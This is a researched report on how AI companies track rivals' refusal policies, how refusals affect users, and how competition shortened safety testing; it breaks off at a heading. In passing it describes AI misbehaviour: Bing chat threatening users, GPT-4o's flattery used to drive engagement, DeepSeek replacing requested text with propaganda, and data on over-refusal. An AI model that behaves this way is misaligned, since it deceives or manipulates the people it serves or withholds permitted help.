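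Anthropic found that Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the highest rate of the six models tested, although Meta had reported less than 2%. Both figures may well be right, because the companies asked different things. But a competitor whose chatbot refused about 5% of political questions would look stricter than Llama 4 by Meta's figure and less strict by Anthropic's. To find out which was true, it would have to put the same questions to both models.

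### People who change jobs

People who move between AI companies may know why their former employer has a rule, what its tests found and which launches it plans. Some have been senior, such as Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very capable AI and joined Anthropic in May 2024.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law forbid an employee hired from a rival to hand over its documents, but the employee may still remember that a certain filter blocked too many nurses asking about drug doses. Lessons like this are probably the most useful knowledge new hires bring, and the hardest for an outsider to trace. They also go out of date, because a company may rewrite its rules several times in the year after somebody leaves.

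### Spotting a change that nobody announced

To detect an unannounced change to a rival's rules, a company has to ask the rival's product the same questions repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system that does this. A company could use the same method to learn much the same things.

The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia pages on these 421 social issues and translated them into Chinese. In the summer of 2025, the system sent every page to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek about every two weeks and asked them to repeat the text. The researchers added GPT-5 after its release in August. Encyclopedia articles should give a chatbot little reason to refuse,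 so a refusal suggests that something about the subject triggered it. The system also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violence, sexual content and similar material.

| System | Share of all pages refused or flagged | Share for sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
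| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Some of this was already known. Chinese law restricts what DeepSeek can say, and OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less. But the system also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. That same week, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues mention the bill as a possible cause, but they don't know whether OpenAI changed a policy, and the refusals could be a side effect of another update.

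The percentages for single topics also depend on very few pages. The 20% for abortion represents two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". A model may also refuse a request once and accept it the next time, so the researchers sent some requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. A competitor that sent that request only once would have had a one-in-four chance of concluding that GPT-4.1 doesn't refuse the page.

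Even the overall fall from 3.9% to 1.2% is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 often said that a text was too long to repeat, and such answers made up 69.8% of its refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates would be

- GPT-4.1: 3.9% × (1 − 0.698) ≈ 1.2%
- GPT-5: 1.2% × (1 − 0.052) ≈ 1.1%

and nearly all of the difference disappears. It may be wrong to leave them out, because length wasn't always a convincing reason. GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs partly for its length, but there were more than 380 cases in which it repeated a longer article. So a rival could conclude from the same data that OpenAI had become much more permissive or that it had hardly changed.

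The count also leaves out responses that neither openly refuse nor do what the user asked. DeepSeek, when asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, instead produced a passage calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or cut out the graphic parts. If a company trains its model to respond this way more often, the refusal rate can fall even though users get no more of what they asked for.

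Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs on the three models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating each request enough times to measure random variation could raise the cost a hundredfold. A university group would struggle to pay over a million dollars a year, but OpenAI or Google could easily afford it. Large AI companies can therefore track one another's refusals far better than the public can, though it isn't known whether they do it this thoroughly.

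### What stays hidden

Testing a product doesn't show how the company decided what the product should refuse. Companies have unpublished internal guidelines, and the public saw Meta's rules for its chatbots only because somebody leaked them. Filter settings are usually private too. If a chatbot answers a question that it refused last week, the company may have retrained the model or made a filter less strict. It may also be briefly testing a looser setting on a small share of users.

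Companies publish much less about their safety tests than about their rules. Only 4 of the 13 developers that Wan and colleagues scored tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Three of them, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for others to repeat those tests. A company that wants to know whether a competitor's filter stops 60% or 99% of dangerous requests usually has to run its own attacks on it.

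The average score in this index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. These scores may overstate the decline, because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same and the new ones were often stricter. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. IBM got 95, while Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. The makers of the best-known chatbots therefore have less public information about one another than about IBM.

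Companies can find even less information about AI agents, products that carry out tasks such as booking a trip or filling in forms. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Chat products had fewer gaps than the rest, but 44% of their items were still missing. Developers of only four agents had published a system card for the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers describe the safety of the underlying model but say little about the agent built on it. A company may know that a rival's shopping agent runs on GPT, for instance, without knowing whether the agent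 asks before it spends a user's money.

A missing item doesn't mean the company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues recorded what they could find in public. When they asked developers to correct the entries, they got substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. A competitor that finds nothing likewise can't tell whether the other company skipped a test or kept the results to itself.

A company can see some of what its rivals plan to release. Nine of the 13 developers in the transparency index published some kind of roadmap, but a rival is unlikely to learn from one that a launch is three weeks away or that the time for testing has been halved. The reasons for a change are even harder to discover. Companies choose what to put in their change logs, and they sometimes make revisions that they don't mention when describing an update.

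### Acting on a mistaken picture

Because so much is hidden, a company may respond to something its rival never did, as the United States did in the missile race of the 1950s. Suppose a company's testers find that a rival has begun to answer detailed questions about mixing medicines, and they report that the rival has dropped its ban. In fact, the rival has replaced the ban with a system that reviews whole conversations and cuts off users who seem to be planning an overdose. The company drops its own ban but doesn't build a review system, because its testers never saw one. It has weakened its safeguards by copying only part of a change that might have been a correction when the rival made it.

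Mistakes can also make a company stricter. If testers run into a rival's temporary filter that blocks every question about an election, they may conclude that the rival's lawyers have spotted a legal risk, and their own company may add a similar filter. It's hard to say which kind of mistake is more common, but loosening is probably easier to notice, because users post screenshots of surprising answers and customers complain that a competitor allows more.

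### Imitation or coincidence?

People outside the companies have less information still, and they often have to work out from similar behaviour whether one company copied another. The transparency index shows how difficult this is. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions. If each company's points had fallen at random among the questions, the expected number of matches would be about

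100 × (0.46 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.65) ≈ 51.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much more alike than we would expect by chance. But some questions are easy or hard for every company, which produces matches without any copying. xAI and Midjourney matched on 88 questions, even more than OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly because both disclosed very little. Each scored 14 out of 100, so they had to match on at least 72 questions.

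OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all five scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues considered whether the forum coordinates what its members disclose, and knew of no evidence that it does. They suggest instead that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. In that case, the five could get similar scores without considering what the others disclose.

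Regulation can also make one company appear to follow another. Google's safety framework now mentions the risk that AI could manipulate people harmfully, which is also listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If another company adds that risk next month, it may appear to be following Google when both are following the code. Tao and colleagues found that edits to privacy policies tend to coincide with a company's own product launches or with action by regulators. OpenAI, for example, explained its legal basis for using personal data about a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023.

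Similar wording is better evidence of copying than similar practice. Two companies could easily decide independently to store users' feedback, but they are unlikely to describe it independently in almost the same words. The overlap between xAI's policy and Anthropic's is therefore fairly good evidence that the text, at least, has a common source. Refusals rarely provide such evidence. If two chatbots both stop answering a question about abortion pills in September, no one can tell from the refusals alone whether one company was following the other or both were responding to events in Texas.

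There is very little direct evidence of what companies do with what they learn. The reports about Google's contractors and OpenAI's use of Claude, which are among the best available, show that employees or contractors compared a rival's answers with their own company's, including on sensitive subjects. They don't show that anyone changed a rule as a result.

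## Do users leave products that refuse or restrict them?

A company that learns of a rival's laxer rule has a commercial reason to copy it only if its own rule drives users away. People complain loudly about refusals, but someone angry that a chatbot wouldn't write a dirty limerick may still use it the next day for help with a spreadsheet. AI companies can measure whether refusals make their own customers leave, but they rarely publish the results. The public evidence comes from chat logs that users agreed to share, experiments, and a few occasions when a company took away something users liked.

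### What happens right after a refusal

People who make risky requests tend to leave early whether or not the chatbot refuses, so simply comparing conversations in which it refused the first request with those in which it answered overstates the effect of refusals. Users of Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but most of that gap was due to the kind of request they had made.

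Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studies the effect of refusals by using the element of chance in whether a model refuses a given request. One request, for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4. The model refused nine times and complied once. If chance decided which users were refused, any difference in what they did next is probably due to the refusal.

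Kireyev's study covers first messages that OpenAI's moderation filter rated as at least slightly risky. An AI model labelled each reply as a refusal or not, and Kireyev recorded whether the user wrote again. Exact duplicates are rare, so Kireyev also used similar requests. Software converted each request into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for requests that had similar meanings. A statistical model then used these numbers to estimate how likely the chatbot was to refuse each request, and how likely the user was to continue if it answered. The effect of refusing is the difference between the share of users who continued after a refusal and the estimated share who would have continued after an answer.

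The March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused the first request in 884 risky conversations. Kireyev's figures imply that the user wrote again in 16.5% of them, or about 146, and would have written again in about 33.9%, or 300, if GPT-4 had answered. The refusals therefore ended roughly 154 conversations that would otherwise have continued, a difference of 17.4 percentage points.

Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. Some come from LMSYS, a public demo where people could try many models in 2023. The rest come from WildChat, a free website that offered OpenAI's models. Kireyev used both a sample of WildChat's general traffic and a larger sample of only risky requests.

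| Model | Conversations | Change in share who write again (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
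| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13B, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

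The first seven rows show statistically significant losses of about 3 to 17 points. The other six don't, but that isn't always evidence that there was no loss. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini rules out a loss of more than one point, while the estimate for GPT-4o mini on risky requests is compatible with a loss of 11 points.

The loss shrank across the three GPT-4 versions and is close to zero for GPT-4.1 mini, the newest model in the table. Users may have got used to refusals, or newer models may refuse more gracefully. The change might also only reflect who was using the site. Only 1,017 users produced the 20,690 GPT-4.1 mini conversations, and 96% of the conversations came from users who had more than one. For GPT-4o, the loss was 7.6 points in one sample and 2.9 in the other, although the model was the same.

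Writing again after a refusal isn't a sign of satisfaction either. Kireyev had an AI model sort the messages that people sent after a refusal. Of those that weren't blank, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to trick or bully the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again and often got people what they wanted, which probably explains why the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is positive.

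### From a lost message to a lost customer

These losses apply only to conversations in which the model refused. In the general sample, GPT-4o refused 540 risky first requests out of 14,848 conversations of all kinds. If each refusal raised the chance of the conversation ending early by 7.6 percentage points, refusals ended about 41 conversations early, or 0.3% of the total. A general-purpose chatbot could stop refusing altogether with little change in its traffic, unless the users annoyed by refusals are also its heaviest or best-paying ones.

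The data also end at the user's next message, so they don't show whether someone who gave up went to another chatbot, searched Google or just stopped for the day. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the cases where customers abandoned it for good came after a single failure to make progress. One bad exchange may therefore be enough to lose a user, but the figure doesn't measure how many people had a bad exchange and stayed. Bank customers also want a balance or a transfer rather than a story about hypnosis, so they may react differently when a chatbot fails them.

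The study has other limits. The conversations are in English, and the newest date from July 2025. The people who used these two sites were often enthusiasts testing what a model would do, and they could switch models or reload a free page without losing a subscription or chat history. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products. The method also assumes that nothing besides the measured content of a request affects both the refusal and the user's next move. A phrase from a known trick for getting around safeguards, for example, might affect both.

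Companies don't face most of these problems. Kireyev puts the cost of labelling a thousand conversations at about 30 cents, and a company can follow its own users for months. OpenAI and Google probably know much better than outsiders how refusals affect whether their users stay.

### Choosing between two answers

Refusals look much worse when people can see what another model would have said. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and the rest lost or tied. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to real-time data", won 16%.

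Whether a company can safely win those votes back depends on the kind of request it refused. Pasch ran the requests that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which didn't flag 70% of them. Many of the unflagged requests were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals lost 55% of the votes on unflagged requests and 43% on flagged ones. Pasch's counts imply about 1,020 lost votes on unflagged requests and 340 on flagged ones, so roughly three-quarters of the losses came from unflagged requests. The filter surely misses some harmful requests, but a company could probably recover most of these votes by correcting mistaken refusals, with little erosion of its safety commitments.

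It wouldn't recover all of them, because people also dislike refusals that are clearly justified. The refusal won only 15% of votes even when the request was about something illegal.

Voting on Chatbot Arena is free, and its voters choose to spend their time comparing models. In ordinary use, people rarely see two chatbots' answers side by side. But *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that the industry widely cites the rankings these votes produce, so refusals could hurt a company's reputation even if none of its own customers left. Pasch's regression puts the win-rate penalty for an ethical refusal at about 37 points. By that estimate, refusing one request in ten on ethical grounds would lower a model's overall win rate by nearly 4 points.

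### Refusing more politely

A company that loses users over refusals doesn't have to choose between keeping the rule and dropping it. It can also change how the model declines. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. They gave participants a motive for each request. Somebody asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book, or might want jokes to rework into something offensive. The chatbot then replied in one of five ways:

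- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of something related
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and never says it is refusing
- a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second, lowering ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants acted out made almost no difference. They were role-playing, and people who say they would use a chatbot again may not do so, but Kireyev's logs are consistent with these results. Short refusals by GPT-4 Turbo led to a drop of about 17 points and long ones to a drop of about 10, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

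Explaining occasional refusals also raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, a 2026 experiment, but people still preferred answers that the AI had made up. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores would therefore conclude that its chatbot should make up answers rather than refuse. However, seeing some refusals didn't make people significantly less satisfied with the chatbot's other answers.

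Few of the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested used partial compliance often, and most of the scoring models that companies use in training rated it poorly. So companies could probably annoy users less without helping them do more harm. But partial compliance hides the refusal. A nurse who gets a vague answer about a drug dose may not realise that the chatbot is holding something back, whereas after an open refusal the nurse would look the dose up elsewhere.

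### When a company takes something away

A refusal is a small annoyance. The loudest protests have come when a company removed something that people had already built a habit around.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game that the Utah company Latitude launched in December 2019, using OpenAI's technology. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021, reproduced in the AI Incident Database) reports that in spring 2021 OpenAI discovered some players were getting the game to write sexual stories about children, and told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude switched on a filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*. Simonite mentions complaints that a player couldn't write about an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. Players also learned that moderators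 would read their private stories. Latitude admitted that it should have told players about the filter test, in a statement quoted in VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*.

Many players left for NovelAI, HoloAI or KoboldAI, the last of which people could run on their own computers. Latitude partly gave way in August and stopped having staff read stories. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* now acknowledges that the early filter banned some players by mistake, and that many weren't to blame for the offending text because some of it was in the material Latitude had used to train the game. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) says Latitude and OpenAI reached a compromise in which the game would send requests that tripped OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player.

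It's hard to separate players' anger at the rule from their anger at how Latitude enforced it. Few players would have defended the stories that OpenAI objected to, but many objected to strangers reading their own. Zou's survey, five years later, suggests how much people mind this. When respondents chose between hypothetical subscription plans, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, more than any other privacy feature tested.

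Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 on 24 November 2022. It had excluded from the training data any picture that an automatic classifier gave a 10% or higher chance of being unsafe, mainly to keep out pornography. It had also replaced the part that interprets prompts, so asking for a picture in a named artist's style no longer worked as well. Users complained that the new version was prudish and bad at drawing people. They could keep using the previous version instead of finding a competitor, because they already had it on their computers and Stability AI couldn't take it back.

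On 7 December the company released version 2.1, which it had trained further with the classifier's threshold raised to 98%. It said the first filter had removed too many harmless pictures of people. The release was largely a correction, and it took less than two weeks. Many users stayed with version 1.5 anyway, and hobbyists went on building their own models from it for years. It is unclear how much of this was due to the filter and how much to the other change.

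About half the users of Replika, a companion app, were in a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could get sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company then strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

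On 24 March the company let users who had joined before February have their old companions back, but it didn't offer this to newer users. Some people had moved to rival companion apps by then. De Freitas and colleagues studied grief and mental health, which are a poor guide to cancellations because users who mourn a companion may be the least likely to delete the app.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The company presented the removal as a way to simplify the product, not as a safety measure. GPT-4o was known for its warmth and flattery, and many users felt they had lost a friend. They protested online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying users, and it returned within days.

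Users could make these companies retreat, which took between a day and four months. The restrictions were prompted by a supplier, a worry about pornography, a regulator and a product launch, not by a rival. Alternatives mattered once the restrictions were in place, most clearly for AI Dungeon and Stable Diffusion, whose users could get nearly the same thing elsewhere. Replika users could switch to another companion app, but they would not have the same companion there.

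### How many people care?

People remember these four episodes because users revolted. They rarely write about bans that few users minded, so the list makes users look more hostile to restrictions than they are.

The GPT-4o case shows that a vocal group of users can be very small. When OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's following, because people on the free plan couldn't choose it. But if about 5% of users subscribe, 0.1% of all users is still only about 2% of subscribers.

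Survey answers also suggest that refusals often irritate users but seldom drive them away. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 26 of 170 people named censorship as their greatest frustration, making it the second most common choice after made-up answers. They complained especially about ChatGPT and Claude, yet users rated these two at least as highly as any other chatbot. Grok's users gave its content policy as their main reason for choosing it, but there were only 26 of them, and they were slightly less satisfied. Zou found that 20% of American AI users had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2% relied on it most. A looser policy may attract people for the occasional request that ChatGPT refuses without persuading them to switch. Grok also differs from ChatGPT in many other ways, so its small share doesn't prove that users care little about permissiveness.

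Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reach a similar conclusion from Chatbot Arena votes. They estimate that companies with closed models refuse more but keep larger market shares because their answers are better. Their refusals let weaker open models compete for risky requests. If every model had to follow the same policy, the leading companies might gain share. A strict company with a clearly better product can therefore lose some of these requests and still keep a larger share, but the pressure to loosen its policy should grow as rivals catch up in quality.

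Some users want restrictions. In *AI-induced sexual harassment*, a 2025 analysis of Replika reviews, people who had wanted a friend or someone to talk to about their problems complained that the app kept making sexual advances. Some accused the company of using sex to sell subscriptions. A single policy for everyone could lose Replika either these users or its romantic users, depending on how strict it is, which is a good argument for a setting that each person can change.

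Users also don't always pay for the product themselves. In Zou's survey, only 28% of paid Copilot plans were personal, and an employer or school provided the rest. An employer is unlikely to switch because Copilot won't write erotica, but may well switch if it does. Advertisers are usually wary of appearing next to sexual or violent material. Parents can delete an app even if their child loves it, and Character.AI's limits on minors probably pleased many of them. Strictness can also attract users directly, as it seems to have done when some people moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026.

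The pressure to loosen restrictions is therefore likely to be strongest in companion apps and image generators, where the restricted feature may be the reason people pay. For a general chatbot, refusing harmful requests probably drives away few customers. Managers may still act because they fear losing customers, and they hear more from angry users than from contented ones. OpenAI's internal "code orange" memo of October 2025 suggests that its managers were worried about how users were responding to a safer ChatGPT.

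## Do companies cut testing and caution when a rival gains ground?

The "code orange" memo is one of several documented cases in which managers seem to have hurried a product, or made it less cautious, because a competitor was gaining. A company under pressure can launch before its staff finish testing, or it can make lasting changes to how the product behaves. The evidence that rivals influence these decisions is considerably better for launch dates. A hurried launch can often be checked against a competitor's event the next day and the memories of employees who were there. A change in a chatbot's behaviour is harder to attribute to a rival, because behaviour changes with each round of training, often for several reasons at once.

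### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try only limited demonstrations. Two Google engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left in 2021, frustrated that the company wouldn't release their chatbot, and founded Character.AI. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers would damage its reputation.

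Google's managers soon changed course. In January 2023, The New York Times described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. A "green lane" would shorten reviews of products' fairness and other ethical issues. Google planned to unveil more than 20 AI products that year. It told the newspaper it was still testing its AI technology internally to make sure the technology was helpful and safe.

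Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and the next day Microsoft launched Bing chat, which used OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Bard opened to the public in March. Bloomberg then spoke to 18 current and former Google employees and saw internal documents. Staff who tried Bard before the launch had found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving, and one had begged colleagues not to release it. Employees also said that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that senior leaders had seen the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

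The slides and the employees' accounts are stronger evidence than the order of events alone, because they show managers planning to speed up safety reviews within two months of a rival's launch. No new law or court ruling explains those plans better. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, came close to confirming the rival's influence in October 2025, when he said that in a different world Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later, and that after ChatGPT appeared "the window had shifted".

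Pichai's remark also suggests that Google was partly correcting for too much caution. ChatGPT often made things up and people loved it anyway, so Google could reasonably conclude that it had overestimated how badly the public would take mistakes. But the public's tolerance doesn't justify shortening a fairness review, which is meant to find problems that most users never notice.

Microsoft was in a hurry too. According to The New York Times, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that the first company to launch often wins in the long run and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". He thought it would be a fatal error to worry about things that Microsoft could fix later. After its launch, Bing chat threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because long ones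 seemed to confuse the model. This fixed the problem but made the product stricter than it had been at launch.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. A series of lawsuits now focuses on the launch. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine brought after their 16-year-old son died by suicide in April 2025, following months of conversations with ChatGPT.

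In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. When Sam Altman learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, he allegedly moved the launch up to 13 May and overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). The complaint cites press reports for its claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into one week, but gives no source for the claim about Google.

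The main press report, published by The Washington Post in July 2024, cited an employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, acknowledged that the timetable was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners on safety.

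The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. His account is more useful than an anonymous one because he gave his name. But he left OpenAI in February 2024, so he can't have seen the final weeks before GPT-4o's launch from the inside.

That week was only part of the testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes more than 100 outside red teamers who worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, so some of their work took place after the public already had the text version. OpenAI held back the new voice features for longer, and in June it delayed them by another month, partly to improve how the model detected and refused certain content. The company seems to have hurried the part it needed for the announcement and taken more time over the rest.

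It is harder to say whether a longer test would have protected users like Adam Raine. The preparedness team tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, so another month might not have revealed anything about conversations with a suicidal teenager. The complaint describes a different weakness, which is that OpenAI had apparently tested GPT-4o with single questions. The model scored 100% on those for handling requests for self-harm instructions. The score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI retested it using conversations with several turns for the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. More weeks of testing with single questions would probably have produced the same perfect score. A team with more time might have thought to test whole conversations, but that is a guess.

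### Did the rules on self-harm change too?

The family also alleges a change that lasted much longer than a rushed week. The complaint describes three versions of OpenAI's rules:

- From July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.
- On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, the first Model Spec told the model to give users space to feel heard and to offer crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
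- In February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

The complaint presents this as removing a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the 2022 wording covers content that encourages or depicts self-harm, which doesn't clearly include a user who says they feel suicidal. There is also a decent case for changing a rule under which a chatbot might answer such a user with only "I can't answer that". But Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME that the new rules contradicted each other, because the model had to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. The new approach depends on the model judging each conversation well, and GPT-4o's score on longer conversations suggests that it often didn't.

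The evidence that a rival influenced OpenAI is weak here. The family says OpenAI changed the rules to increase engagement, and doesn't name any competitor with a looser rule on suicide. Google's conference could explain why OpenAI launched a model on a particular Monday in May, but not why it revised a rule on self-harm nine months later.

### What have the courts added?

OpenAI answered the Raine complaint in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that GPT-4o had gone through extensive mental-health testing before launch, according to Times of AI. The family's lawyer complained that OpenAI had not addressed the claim that it rushed the model to market (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide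 Lawsuit*). Even if OpenAI is right about the testing, that doesn't explain why it chose to launch on 13 May.

Later plaintiffs have repeated the allegation without adding much evidence for it. In the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose daughter died by suicide alleges that Altman overruled the safety team because he feared OpenAI was falling behind. She relies on the same remark about the launch party. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also cites Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, who accused him of "creating chaos". If true, these accusations are good reasons to doubt Altman's account of any decision, but neither concerns Google or the launch date.

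Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, in complaints that share long identical passages. The states accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and of using flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and a California proceeding now combines many of the private cases.

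The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. To win, they have to show that OpenAI misled people, but not why it hurried, so a court could find against OpenAI without deciding whether Google had anything to do with it. The cases may still help answer that question, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages about why Altman chose the date. For now, the claim that OpenAI hurried because of Google rests on the one-day gap, anonymous employees and the plaintiffs' own allegations. On this evidence, OpenAI probably chose the date with Google in mind, but it is much less certain how much testing it gave up as a result.

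### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, compared with several months in the past, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure from competitors for the shorter testing times.

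OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The reply has some merit, because a program can send a model thousands of known dangerous requests overnight. A week of testing in 2025 may therefore have covered more of them than a month in 2022. But automation is less useful for what the GPT-4 tester described, which was discovering a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

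METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supported part of the report under its own name. When OpenAI released o3 a few days later, METR said it had tested the model in a relatively short time with only simple tools, and that more testing effort would probably reveal greater abilities. So it is fairly well established that some outside testers had little time.

The reason for the shorter testing is less clear. The anonymous sources cited competition in general and didn't name a particular launch that OpenAI was trying to beat. OpenAI was also releasing models far more often than in 2023, and spending six months testing each one would have slowed it down a great deal. But competition is probably one reason it released them so often. A gradual change like this may matter more than a single rushed week because it affects every later model, but it is harder to trace to a particular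 rival.

### The flattering update

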